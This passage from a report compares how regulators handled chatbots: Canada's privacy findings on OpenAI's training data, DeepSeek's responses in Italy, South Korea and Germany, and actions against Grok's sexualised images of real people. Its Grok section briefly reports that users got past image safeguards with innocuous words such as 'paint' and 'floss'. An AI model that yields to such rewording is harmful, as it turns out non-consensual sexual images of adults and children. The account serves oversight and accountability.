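Canada's privacy regulators examined ChatGPT more fully than any of the other authorities. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened a case in April 2023, after one person complained that OpenAI had used their data without consent. In May it closed that complaint and began a broader investigation with its counterparts in Québec, British Columbia and Alberta. According to the federal office's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the four wanted to pool their expertise and spare themselves and OpenAI duplicate work.

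Investigators interviewed OpenAI employees, some at the company's San Francisco headquarters. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, in the federal office's laboratory from November 2023 to May 2024. They created accounts, tried the data export tool, looked for warnings about accuracy and checked which people the system treated as public figures.

OpenAI disputed the offices' jurisdiction, partly because it had no staff or establishment in Canada before it launched ChatGPT there. It also argued that the laws do not cover text that people generate for private use. The offices pointed to its Canadian customers. By January 2024, ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada, including several hundred thousand who paid.

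All four offices accepted that developing a chatbot is a legitimate purpose, but they objected to the amount and kind of data that OpenAI collected for it. More than 99% of the data for the first training stage came from publicly accessible web pages, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). These included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics and spread rumours about each other, and where children post. OpenAI had excluded some types of site, such as pornographic ones, but the offices thought its filters were too weak and its collection was excessive.

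The offices were more lenient about users' own chats, which OpenAI used in a later stage of training. OpenAI had separated the chats from user accounts and run them through a tool that removed some identifying details. The offices judged that the benefits were in proportion to the remaining risk, so the purpose was appropriate. OpenAI still needed a valid form of consent or notice, and the offices reached different conclusions on this because their four laws differed.

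### Why the four offices reached different outcomes

The federal office found that OpenAI had no valid consent for scraping. OpenAI argued that people who post publicly give implied consent. The office replied that implied consent does not cover sensitive information or uses people would not expect, and in 2022 few people expected a company to train a chatbot on their old forum posts. It said that OpenAI also needed express consent to train on users' chats.

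The office nevertheless rated the complaint "conditionally resolved", which means that the company broke the law but has made or promised adequate changes. It did so because a new filter removes much of the personal data before training, OpenAI has retired the older models, and the public now understands better how companies train AI. Public awareness is the weakest of these reasons. Under it, scraping becomes more acceptable partly because companies have done so much of it that people expect it. Knowing about a practice also doesn't give people a way to refuse it.

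The **British Columbia and Alberta** commissioners agreed with the federal office's findings on consent but rated the complaint unresolved. Their statutes set out more specifically when an organisation may do without consent, so they said they had less room to interpret them flexibly. Each law has an exception for "publicly available" information, but regulations define that term narrowly, and much of what anyone can read online falls outside it. The commissioners concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not obtain it. Better filtering reduces the amount of personal data in a model, but OpenAI would still lack consent for the rest. Taken at face value, their reasoning also applies to OpenAI's current models and to almost any chatbot that a company has trained on the open web.

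Both commissioners can issue binding orders, but in this case they joined the shared recommendations and agreed to help monitor whether OpenAI keeps its promises. So their stricter legal conclusion has not led to a stricter remedy so far.

**Québec** approached consent through the duty to inform people. It found that OpenAI had not adequately documented how it informed the people whose data it scraped, or how it obtained consent where the law required it. For chats, Québec alone distinguished between groups of users, finding that OpenAI had properly informed account holders and mobile app users but not people using the free web version. It also held that its law required OpenAI to leave training on users' chats switched off by default. None of OpenAI's commitments to the offices changes the default setting.

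Québec's regulator rated consent and data retention unresolved. It considered OpenAI's purposes, its handling of individual rights and its general accountability conditionally resolved. Because of how its statute is written, the regulator made no finding on accuracy or on openness about the models. It added its own recommendations and said it might later investigate further or make orders.

The offices shared an investigation, including its evidence, interviews and laboratory tests, so they agreed on the facts. They still reached three different results because they applied different statutes.

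### Can a developer train on scraped personal data?

Italy's regulator, the Garante, told OpenAI to choose either consent or legitimate interests as its legal basis. OpenAI chose legitimate interests, and the Garante left it to Ireland to decide whether that choice was valid. On the legal basis, the Garante found only that OpenAI had chosen too late and told nobody.

The choice matters because legitimate interests can justify using people's data without asking them first, as long as they can object. An opt-out form could therefore largely satisfy European law, but it would not help in British Columbia and Alberta, because nobody had opted in. Japan's warning fell between the two and called for consent for sensitive data. OpenAI cannot assume that European authorities will accept legitimate interests, since they unanimously rejected that basis for Clearview's scraping. But OpenAI has a stronger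 case than Clearview, because a chatbot has many uses besides identifying people, and OpenAI can remove names from its training data without defeating the product's purpose.

### Do false statements about people break the accuracy rule?

Three of the Canadian offices said that OpenAI had broken the accuracy requirement. Under Canadian law, information must be as accurate as its purpose requires, so a single invented fact is not automatically a breach. The offices faulted OpenAI for never measuring how accurate ChatGPT was about individuals, although it had tested subjects such as mathematics and history. They also said that its warnings were easy to miss and did not mention personal information, and that users had no reliable way to check an answer, since GPT-3.5 cited no sources and GPT-4 did so inconsistently. One of OpenAI's cofounders had acknowledged that the company's biggest concern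 before launch was the model's tendency to make things up, and that the company launched it after "limited evaluations".

Italy's regulator, the Garante, raised the issue first, in March 2023, and formally charged OpenAI with breaching the GDPR's accuracy principle. OpenAI replied that no language model can be fully accurate and that it had warned users from the start. Like the European taskforce on ChatGPT, the Garante was not persuaded that warnings were enough. But it classed the alleged breach as ongoing and passed it to Ireland without a finding. The Polish and noyb complaints concern the same problem. More than three years after the Garante raised it, the only known rulings on the merits are Canadian.

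### What protection do children need?

Italy and Canada were concerned about different children. The Garante focused on those using ChatGPT, who might get answers unsuitable for their age. OpenAI's terms required a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17, but the company couldn't tell which users were in that age group. OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification. The Garante pointed to OpenAI's own terms and replied that, because the company said it processed users' data under a contract, it had to be able to show that a teenager's contract was valid. The Garante dropped a separate charge about children's consent to data processing, because OpenAI was not relying on consent to provide the service.

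The Canadian offices examined seven issues, and age checks were not among them. Their findings discussed children as people whose information OpenAI had scraped. OpenAI made one commitment about children, promising to test a measure that makes its models refuse when users ask for the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives. The two countries' positions do not conflict, but a company that met one country's demands would have done almost nothing to meet the other's.

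### Access, correction and deletion

The authorities came closest to agreement on people's rights over their data, partly because the technology limited what they could ask for. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that it cannot currently remove what a trained model has learned about a person, because the model holds billions of numerical settings and no copy of the original text. When someone asks for a correction or deletion, OpenAI can try to adjust the model. Otherwise, it uses a blocklist to stop ChatGPT from mentioning the person's details and filters those details out of future training data.

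In April 2023, Italy had accepted deletion where correction was impossible. The Canadian offices called OpenAI's approach pragmatic but found a serious gap. OpenAI acts only when it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking, and someone with a common name may never be able to prove that. If such a person asks what the training data contains about them, OpenAI will say only whether their name appears in it.

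The offices also criticised the tool that lets users download their account data. Its output was hard to read and sometimes incomplete, and OpenAI made it difficult to find out how to ask for more. Québec's office disagreed with the other three on many other issues, but all four agreed that OpenAI had failed on individual rights.

### Which changes can be traced to regulators

OpenAI made many changes to ChatGPT while these cases were under way. The evidence that a particular authority caused them varies.

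| Change | Date | Who it reached | Connection to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about training, shown before sign-up | April 2023 | All users | Italy ordered it |
| Form for non-users to object to training or request deletion | April 2023 | People in Europe | Italy ordered it; OpenAI confirmed it had no such system before |
| Age question at sign-up and for existing users | April 2023 | Users in Italy; wider reach unclear | Italy ordered it |
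| Age verification by an outside company | Autumn 2023 | Users in Italy only | Italy ordered it |
| Retirement of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | July 2024 and April 2025 | All users | None shown |
| Filter that masks personal data before training | During the Canadian investigation | All users of current models | Possible, but not shown |
| Web search with cited sources | During the Canadian investigation | Users who activate search | Possible, but not shown |
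| Tests of factual accuracy for GPT-5, including biographies | During the Canadian investigation | All users, indirectly | Possible, but not shown |
| Blocking of single details about a public figure | During the Canadian investigation | Not stated | Possible, but not shown |
| Formal limits on how long it keeps data | During the Canadian investigation | Not stated | Possible, but not shown |
| Blog post on privacy for Canadians | Due May 2026 | Canada | Promised to the Canadian offices |
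| Training notice before the first prompt on the signed-out website | Due August 2026 | Signed-out users; countries not stated | Promised to the Canadian offices |
| Clearer data exports; test of protection for public figures' underage relatives | Due November 2026 | Not stated | Promised to the Canadian offices |

Italy has the strongest claim to have influenced OpenAI. Its data protection authority, the Garante, issued written demands with deadlines, and OpenAI reported back on each one within weeks. At its hearing in 2024, OpenAI told the Garante that its guidance had improved data protection in the models, though it may have said this in the hope of a smaller fine. Italy's influence was also limited. Before Italy blocked ChatGPT, users could already keep their chats out of training by contacting support, an option available from launch, or by using an online form from February 2023. The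 Garante's conditions made it easier to find out how to opt out.

OpenAI applied the Garante's order on age checks narrowly. It hired a firm called Yoti to verify ages with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card, but only for users in Italy. The order also called for blocking anyone who gave an age under 18. When OpenAI simply asked users their age, it turned away only children under 13 and admitted older teenagers who said they had a parent's consent. The Garante later counted this in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine.

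Canada's influence is harder to judge. OpenAI told the offices that it had introduced the filter, the search feature and other measures during the investigation, and that it believed they answered the recommendations. It also maintained that it had always complied with the law in most respects. A search feature that cites sources makes a chatbot more useful, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to build one anyway. It also routinely replaces old models. Canada's influence is easier to see in the seven later commitments, which OpenAI made after direct talks with the offices about what remained unresolved. The longest deadlines were six months from the report's publication, and OpenAI agreed to send the offices quarterly reports until it had met every commitment.

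The changes that reached the most people were mostly those least tied to any one authority. A training filter, for example, affects all users because they share the same model. The demands that authorities could enforce most precisely, such as age verification, were also the easiest for OpenAI to limit to one country.

### Ten days or 37 months

Italy blocked ChatGPT ten days after the leak and four months after the product's launch. Japan's warning and South Korea's fine followed within about four months of the leak. Canada's report came on 6 May 2026, 37 months after the first complaint.

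The Garante could move quickly because an urgent order required only grounds for concern, and the regulator could leave the harder questions for later. Its final decision took another 19 months and then failed in court, so most of Italy's lasting results came in the first few weeks. The Canadian offices took time to test the product and hear OpenAI's answers, and produced findings on accuracy and consent that no European authority has yet matched.

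The delay weakened those findings in one respect. By the time they were published, OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 almost two years earlier and GPT-4 about one year earlier, and had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The offices considered whether OpenAI's new safeguards were adequate, but did not test any of the newer models. The federal office's conclusion that the problems were conditionally resolved therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's account of how the new safeguards work.

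## How did DeepSeek respond to separate orders from Italy and South Korea?

DeepSeek pulled its app from stores in both countries within weeks of its release. It told Italy that European law did not apply to it, but told South Korea that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. The South Korean case ended with DeepSeek making corrections and returning the app to stores. Italy's ban apparently remains in place, although the chatbot was still answering Italian officials ten months after the order.

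### Why regulators noticed DeepSeek

DeepSeek has no offices outside China. It had offered a chatbot on its website since November 2023, including to people in Italy, and released a free app worldwide on 15 January 2025, according to Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM (2025). Millions of people downloaded the app within days, the Garante noted in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025). For a time it was the most downloaded iPhone app, ahead of ChatGPT, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

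DeepSeek disclosed that it kept users' data on servers in China, Tech.co reports in *Italy First To Act on DeepSeek, Making the App Unavailable*. The data included everything people typed or uploaded, and details of their location, devices and networks. Because DeepSeek had no EU establishment, each national authority could open its own case. Ireland's authority sent questions in the same week as Italy's, Pollina reports in *DeepSeek blocked on Apple and Google app stores in Italy*.

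### Italy banned the service in two days

On 28 January 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. It also asked what DeepSeek had used to train its models and how it informed people whose data it had scraped from the web. The Garante gave the company 20 days to answer (*The Italian Data Protection Authority requests information from Deepseek*, 2025).

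DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed the app from Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante issued its order, the *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), a day later.

Officials had checked the service and found that the app was gone but the website still worked. Existing users could log in, and DeepSeek was limiting new registrations only because of a cyberattack. The Garante said it was beyond doubt that DeepSeek offered its service to people in Italy, but gave little reasoning. Under the GDPR, a company does not target Europeans merely because they can open its website. Berlin's data protection authority later had better evidence that DeepSeek offered its service to people in Germany, because the app had a German description in the stores and worked in German.

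The Garante found that DeepSeek had:

- failed to cooperate, because its reply left the main questions unanswered
- published a privacy policy only in English, without a legal basis for each use of data
- made it hard for people to exercise their rights, because it told them so little
- stored data in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires
- appointed no EU representative.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Violating the order could lead to fines and criminal penalties. The Garante called the restriction "definitive", yet issued it urgently, before completing its investigation. It set no conditions for lifting the restriction, whereas in 2023 it had given OpenAI a list of conditions within two weeks of blocking ChatGPT. The order did not decide whether DeepSeek had trained its models lawfully.

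The order seems to have had little effect on the website. On 10 December 2025, AGCM officials asked the chatbot in Italian how it was, and it replied. This seems to conflict with the ban, since DeepSeek cannot run a chat service for people in Italy without processing their data.

The Garante referred to the order in its annual report in July 2026, but Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, a summary of that report, mentions neither a fine nor an end to the ban. There has been no public sign of either since.

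### South Korea asked for corrections

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which had fined OpenAI in 2023, began examining DeepSeek in January 2025. Its investigators found that the app was sending data to servers belonging to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, without telling users, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*.

New downloads of DeepSeek in South Korea stopped on 15 February. The Express Tribune reported that the commission had halted them, but a commission official said DeepSeek had stopped them voluntarily. The official also said the company had admitted giving too little thought to Korean data protection law and had offered to cooperate, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*. The official's version is more likely to be right, although a company under investigation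 is not acting entirely freely.

The PIPC reported on 24 April that, in its first month, the app had sent personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent. One of them, the ByteDance affiliate Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received what people typed into the chatbot and technical details about their devices. DeepSeek said it had shared this information to improve the user experience and had blocked the transfer of prompts since 10 April.

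DeepSeek also lacked safeguards for children under 14. By the time of the findings, it had added age checks and fixed several security weaknesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The commission told it to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had transferred and be more open with users. IAPP calls this an order, while most other accounts, including MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025), call it a recommendation. The app returned to South Korean app stores within days of the findings.

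The commission evidently regards the case as a success. In November 2025, it presented the suspension and corrections in a competition for good public administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. But there is no public evidence that Volcano Engine deleted the prompts it received. No further South Korean action against DeepSeek is publicly known.

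### Berlin turned to Apple and Google

DeepSeek took none of the three options that Berlin's data protection authority gave it on 6 May 2025: withdraw the app from German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there.

Those conditions require data to keep a European level of protection after it leaves the EU. The European Commission can declare that a country provides this protection, but it has not done so for China, so a company sending data there must put its own safeguards in place. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had not shown it had done this, citing Chinese authorities' extensive access to companies' data and users' lack of effective legal remedies in China.

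On 27 June, the Berlin authority reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Three other German state authorities worked closely with it on the measure.

Such a notice obliges a platform to examine the complaint and reach a decision, but not to remove anything. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes Apple and Google judges of complex data protection disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one EU country but remain acceptable in another. This concern is reasonable because an app store has no access to DeepSeek's contracts or servers, which leaves it poorly placed to decide whether the data is safe in China.

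Apple and Google refused to block the app. In its annual report for 2025, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, the Berlin authority said it would file a complaint through the companies' internal procedures and might then seek out-of-court dispute settlement. No outcome was public by late 2026.

### A second Italian authority made a deal

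In Italy, the AGCM opened a separate consumer case in April 2025 because DeepSeek did not clearly warn users that its chatbot could make things up. The only warnings said "for reference only" and were in English, even when someone wrote in Italian.

DeepSeek did not respond to the AGCM's first notice, so the authority published it in its official bulletin in June. In September, DeepSeek attended a hearing and, through lawyers in Milan, submitted *Formulario impegni* (2025), a set of proposed commitments that stressed its "keen interest" in cooperating. It promised:

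- a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, and another on the registration page
- an extra warning on answers about medicine, law and finance
- a full Italian translation of its terms of use
- training for its staff in Italian consumer law
- technical work to reduce false answers.

The AGCM made these commitments binding on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding an infringement. It gave DeepSeek 120 days to report that it had carried them out, and can fine it up to €10 million if it has not. DeepSeek's compliance report is not public, so it is unclear whether the company kept all its commitments. The AGCM later announced the result alongside similar deals with the AI companies Mistral and NOVA AI in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*.

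The AGCM accepted DeepSeek's plan to improve its service for people in Italy even though the Garante had prohibited the company from processing their data. DeepSeek had said in January that it had no plans to enter Italy, but the AGCM noted that the Italian terms would be the first time the company had customised its site for a particular country.

The AGCM asked a third authority, the communications regulator AGCOM, for its opinion. In *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025), AGCOM declined to give one and claimed jurisdiction for itself, arguing that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and therefore fell under the Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. The AGCM replied that DeepSeek searches the web only when a user turns on that function, and even then not for every question. AGCOM reserved the right to act but has announced no case against DeepSeek.

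### Government bans are not enforcement

Several governments have also banned DeepSeek from their own devices or systems. In October 2026, for example, the United States ordered civilian federal agencies to remove it on national security grounds, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). These bans are procurement decisions about what software government staff may use. They do not require a finding that DeepSeek broke the law or any action by the company, and they do not stop the public from using the app.

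### Why did DeepSeek respond differently?

| Authority | What it wanted | What DeepSeek did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garante, Italy | An end to processing the data of people in Italy | Denied that the GDPR applied; removed the app but kept the website open | No sign that the ban has ended or led to a fine |
| PIPC, South Korea | A legal basis for transfers, deletion of prompts and more openness | Suspended downloads and made corrections | App back in stores; no later action known |
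| Berlin | Withdrawal of the app, or lawful handling of data sent to China | Did not comply | Apple and Google refused to block the app; no further outcome public |
| AGCM, Italy | Clearer warnings about false answers | Offered commitments | Case closed without a finding; compliance report not public |

The tone and form of the order cannot explain DeepSeek's first refusal in Italy, because DeepSeek denied that European law applied when it had received only a list of questions and a 20-day deadline. Berlin's regulator also started with a request and several options, and had no more success. A softer approach may have helped in South Korea, but it was not enough by itself.

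The Italian market's value to DeepSeek is harder to assess. The chatbot is free, and DeepSeek told the AGCM that it did no advertising in Italy beyond posting news on its own channels. Losing Italian users may therefore have mattered little to it in January 2025. But by September it had hired Italian lawyers and was offering to adapt its site for Italy, so it evidently saw some value in staying.

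DeepSeek itself appears to have withdrawn the app in both Italy and South Korea, so control over app stores does not explain why it responded differently to the two countries' orders. That control may help explain its response in Germany, where DeepSeek could ignore regulators in Berlin with little consequence as long as Apple and Google kept offering the app.

DeepSeek's responses best fit the explanation that it cooperated when a regulator offered a workable way to resolve the case. The PIPC wanted changes that DeepSeek could make fairly cheaply, and the AGCM was willing to close its case if DeepSeek provided warnings and a translation. The Garante named no conditions for lifting its ban. Berlin offered a way to comply, but it objected partly to Chinese state access to data, which DeepSeek cannot change. Moving European users' data out of China might have helped, but would have been a much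 larger undertaking. However, this explanation cannot account for DeepSeek's first reply to the Garante, which came before the ban.

Two cases are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Italy and South Korea differed in their laws, their demands and the speed of their proceedings, and DeepSeek has not publicly explained its choices. The Berlin and AGCM cases make some explanations less likely, but they also differ from the others in several ways.

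### Downloaded copies are out of reach

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the numerical settings a model learns during training. Anyone can download the weights and run the models on their own computers without using DeepSeek's app, website or servers. Romano therefore describes the models as open-source in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*.

The Garante's order covers only the data that DeepSeek processes through its own service. If an Italian company runs a copy of DeepSeek's model on its own servers, its users' prompts need not go to China. This avoids the problem that worried regulators most, but the order doesn't cover the company, so the Garante would have to bring a new case against it if it mishandled its users' data.

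Other problems remain in downloaded copies of the model. These copies can still invent facts, but the Italian warnings that DeepSeek promised the AGCM appear only in DeepSeek's own service. Any improvements DeepSeek makes to its training would reach only later models, not the copies people already have.

Personal data is hardest to remove when it is in the model itself. In its annual report, the Berlin authority warns that removing it may require deleting or retraining the whole model and, if the developer has published the model, deleting every copy. Even if DeepSeek fully obeyed an order to delete its model, it could not retrieve the copies on other people's computers. The authority therefore argues that people's objections must take effect before training begins.

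## What did regulators do about Grok's sexualised images?

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, and authorities in Europe, Asia, Australia and North America demanded explanations or opened cases. Almost a year later, Canada's federal privacy commissioner appears to be the only regulator to have published full findings about the images. X and xAI had made their main changes by 14 January, before most of the formal cases began.

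### How the images spread

People can use Grok in three ways, and the differences later affected which authorities could act:

- **Grok on X** is a chatbot inside the social network, provided by X Corp.
- **The @Grok account** belongs to xAI. Users tag it in a conversation on X and it replies there, so anyone who can see a public conversation can see the images.
- **Standalone Grok** is xAI's own app and website.

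Images from Grok on X and standalone Grok stay private unless the user shares a link or posts them.

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Grok could make images from August 2024, and the @Grok account could edit them from about April 2025. In July 2025, xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, that was better at preserving a real person's face. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted. The button sent users to the standalone website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

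X and xAI told the Canadian office that "adversarial users" got around Grok's safeguards with harmless-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". The companies began investigating on 28 December. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, aged roughly 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

Nobody knows exactly how many sexualised images Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, estimated that it made about 3 million, or about 11,000 an hour, between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports gave lower figures of more than 6,000 an hour and 1.8 million in total over nearly the same period.

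AI Forensics, another nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The analysis covered only a sample, so it doesn't give a worldwide total.

The Canadian office took no position on the number but noted that the companies had not denied that the images existed. The law scholar Vergnolle (2026) treats CCDH's figure for children as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, but the figure is better read as an estimate. The companies' own figures do little to establish the number. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images from standalone Grok.

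### Who acted, and against which company

| Authority | Law | Target | First formal step | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Grok images on X | Confirmed an investigation by 2 January | No final outcome known |
| India's IT ministry | Platform duties | X | Notice, 3 January | No final outcome known |
| Australia's eSafety Commissioner | Online safety | Grok images | Investigation reported in early January | No final outcome known |
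| Indonesia | Rules on obscene material | Grok | Block, 10 January | Temporary block |
| Malaysia | Communications law | X and xAI | Block, 11 January | Temporary block; legal action announced |
| Ofcom, UK | Online safety | X | Investigation, 12 January | Open, with a narrower scope and no findings |
| Federal privacy commissioner, Canada | Privacy | X and xAI | Investigation, 15 January | Violations found in June; not resolved |
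| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X | Investigation, 26 January | Open; no findings on Grok |
| ICO, UK | Data protection | X and xAI | Investigation, 3 February | Open; no findings |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR | X | Inquiry, announced 17 February | Open; no decision |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection | SpaceX, X and xAI | Lawsuits, 23 November | Before the courts |

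The authorities that acted fastest used powers that did not require them to prove a violation first. India's notice accused X of failing to meet its legal duties as a platform and demanded a report on how it would stop Grok's obscene images. Hendrix and Jahangir report that five days later the government was not fully satisfied with X's reply and was likely to ask for more detail.

Indonesia blocked Grok 17 days after the editing button appeared and summoned X executives for talks. Malaysia also blocked Grok, and both countries described their blocks as temporary. Malaysia's communications regulator said it had already sent notices to X and xAI, and that neither company had dealt with the problem adequately. It offered to keep talking if the companies could show that they complied with Malaysian law, and on 13 January it announced legal action against both.

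Australia's online safety regulator said most of the reports it received concerned adults. It had reviewed some images as possible child exploitation, but by early January none had met the legal threshold. In Brazil, early pressure came from the consumer institute, which requested a suspension, and from Erika Hilton, a member of Congress who reported Grok and X to federal prosecutors and the data protection authority. No final decision from Brazil appears to be public.

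European regulators are investigating X over the same images on different grounds. The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it should have sent the Commission a special risk report first (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2026), is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, built in privacy protections and assessed the impact in advance.

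Ireland is the lead authority for X under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, so X faces one main case under that law. The Commission and the Paris prosecutors could still act in parallel under other laws. By mid-February, French authorities had raided X's Paris offices, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*. Neither the Irish regulator nor the Commission had used such a power. By March, prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to increase X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

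The Irish inquiry and the Commission's case both name X but not xAI. The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on very large platforms, and X is one. Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of X's service or closely related to it, so X should have included Grok in its yearly risk reports. X published three of these reports without assessing Grok. If the Commission accepts Vergnolle's argument, platforms will find it harder to leave an AI tool out of their risk reports on the grounds that a sister company runs it.

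In the United States, California's governor called on the state's attorney general on 14 January to investigate xAI. The attorney general promised to use "all tools" available, but no final outcome is known. Virginia and Oregon sued in November, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). They named SpaceX because it became xAI's parent company in February. xAI is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. New Mexico has also sued and named Musk personally, alleging that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

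### Did regulators cause the January changes?

X and xAI changed Grok in two main steps, on 8 and 14 January. Official pressure grew before and between them:

- **2 to 7 January:** Paris prosecutors confirmed their investigation and India sent its notice. Ofcom demanded an explanation from X, the Commission said it was looking into the matter, and the ICO contacted both companies.
- **8 January:** xAI stopped the @Grok account from responding to requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and limited its image generation to paying X subscribers. The Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok.
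- **9 to 13 January:** Three US senators wrote to Apple and Google. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened its investigation.
- **14 January:** xAI extended the restrictions on sexualised deepfakes to Grok on X and standalone Grok, for paying and non-paying users alike.
- **15 January to 17 February:** Canada, the Commission, the ICO and Ireland opened their formal cases.

The companies introduced the first restrictions before either country blocked Grok and before Ofcom opened its investigation. They were then facing a criminal inquiry, a formal notice from India, and questions from several regulators. The blocks and Ofcom's investigation may have contributed to the wider restrictions on 14 January. The Canadian, Irish and ICO cases and the Commission's formal investigation came too late to have caused either set of restrictions, although the companies may have expected these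 proceedings.

Some evidence suggests that the first restrictions greatly reduced the share of sexualised images. AI Forensics found that close to 10% of the Grok images it sampled on 13 and 14 January showed people in minimal clothing, compared with more than half around New Year. Most of that fall must have come before the second change could have had much effect. But the figures don't show that the filter itself was responsible, because some users may have lost interest or been unwilling to pay.

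Pressure also came from the press and from senators. Newspapers around the world had covered the story since the first days of January. In their letter of 9 January, the senators asked Apple and Google to enforce app-store terms that appeared to ban what Grok was doing. Removal from the app stores would have hurt Grok in every country at once, while Indonesia's block affected only one market. The companies have not said which pressure mattered most, and the events were too close together to tell from the dates.

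CCDH published its estimate of 3 million images on 22 January, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. That was too late to explain the January changes, but four days before the Commission opened its case.

### Canada's findings

The Canadian office investigated X and xAI for five months and published its report on 11 June 2026. It examined whether the companies had valid consent to use people's images in this way and whether a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. It found violations on both questions.

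The office held that the companies needed people's express consent. Sexual images are sensitive, and someone who posts a holiday photograph would not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image. People could also lose their jobs or be blackmailed because of the images. X and xAI admitted that they had no process for asking the people shown for consent.

The office accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a large social network or a public chatbot, but said the companies had created this difficulty by releasing the tool. Since they could not check consent, they needed safeguards strong enough to stop Grok from making such images at all.

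The office accepted that X and xAI had a genuine business interest in offering an image editor, but not in offering one that could make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. It concluded that the harm clearly outweighed the benefit to the companies, and that they could have built better safeguards before launch at a comparable cost. The office offered no detailed cost comparison, but competitors' practices support its view. OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked, although users can sometimes get around the blocks (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

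Much of the criticism concerned the companies' privacy impact assessments, which are meant to identify risks before a product reaches the public. X had assessed an older image model and did not update that assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after Grok Imagine's release. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which it described as just another way to reach existing features. The office disagreed because @Grok posts its images in public, which can cause a different kind of harm.

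xAI had considered that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation. However, it rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and did not consider that large numbers of users might do it at once. Vergnolle found a similar misjudgement in X's reports to the EU, one of which called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". These were documents for different laws on different continents, which suggests that the problem was the companies' approach to risk and not a misunderstanding of one country's rules.

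In its updated assessment, X cited the December incident as evidence that its response plan worked. The office rejected this claim because the companies had taken more than ten days after starting their crisis procedures to introduce the main technical restrictions.

### What the companies promised Canada

The office made five recommendations:

- Suspend Grok Imagine on all X and xAI products until the companies can show that their safeguards are sufficient.
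- Create a formal process within six months for identifying privacy problems with new products.
- Provide an independent audit of the safeguards every year until the problem is fully resolved.
- Show within six months that they regularly look for sexualised deepfakes that get past the safeguards, instead of waiting for an incident.
- Report within three months on progress towards clearer warnings for users and better assessments before release.

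X and xAI disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend the tool, but accepted the other four recommendations. They also promised quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards work. The six-month deadlines fall around 11 December 2026. None of the promised reports or audits appears to be public.

The office rated the complaint "well-founded" and unresolved, which was stricter than the "conditionally resolved" rating it had given OpenAI a month earlier. It wanted evidence that xAI's changes worked, and noted that xAI had described what its new safeguards "will improve" rather than what they had achieved.

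The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) used the case to ask Parliament for the power to issue orders and fines. The day before the report came out, the government introduced a bill with new safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots.

### Are users responsible for the images?

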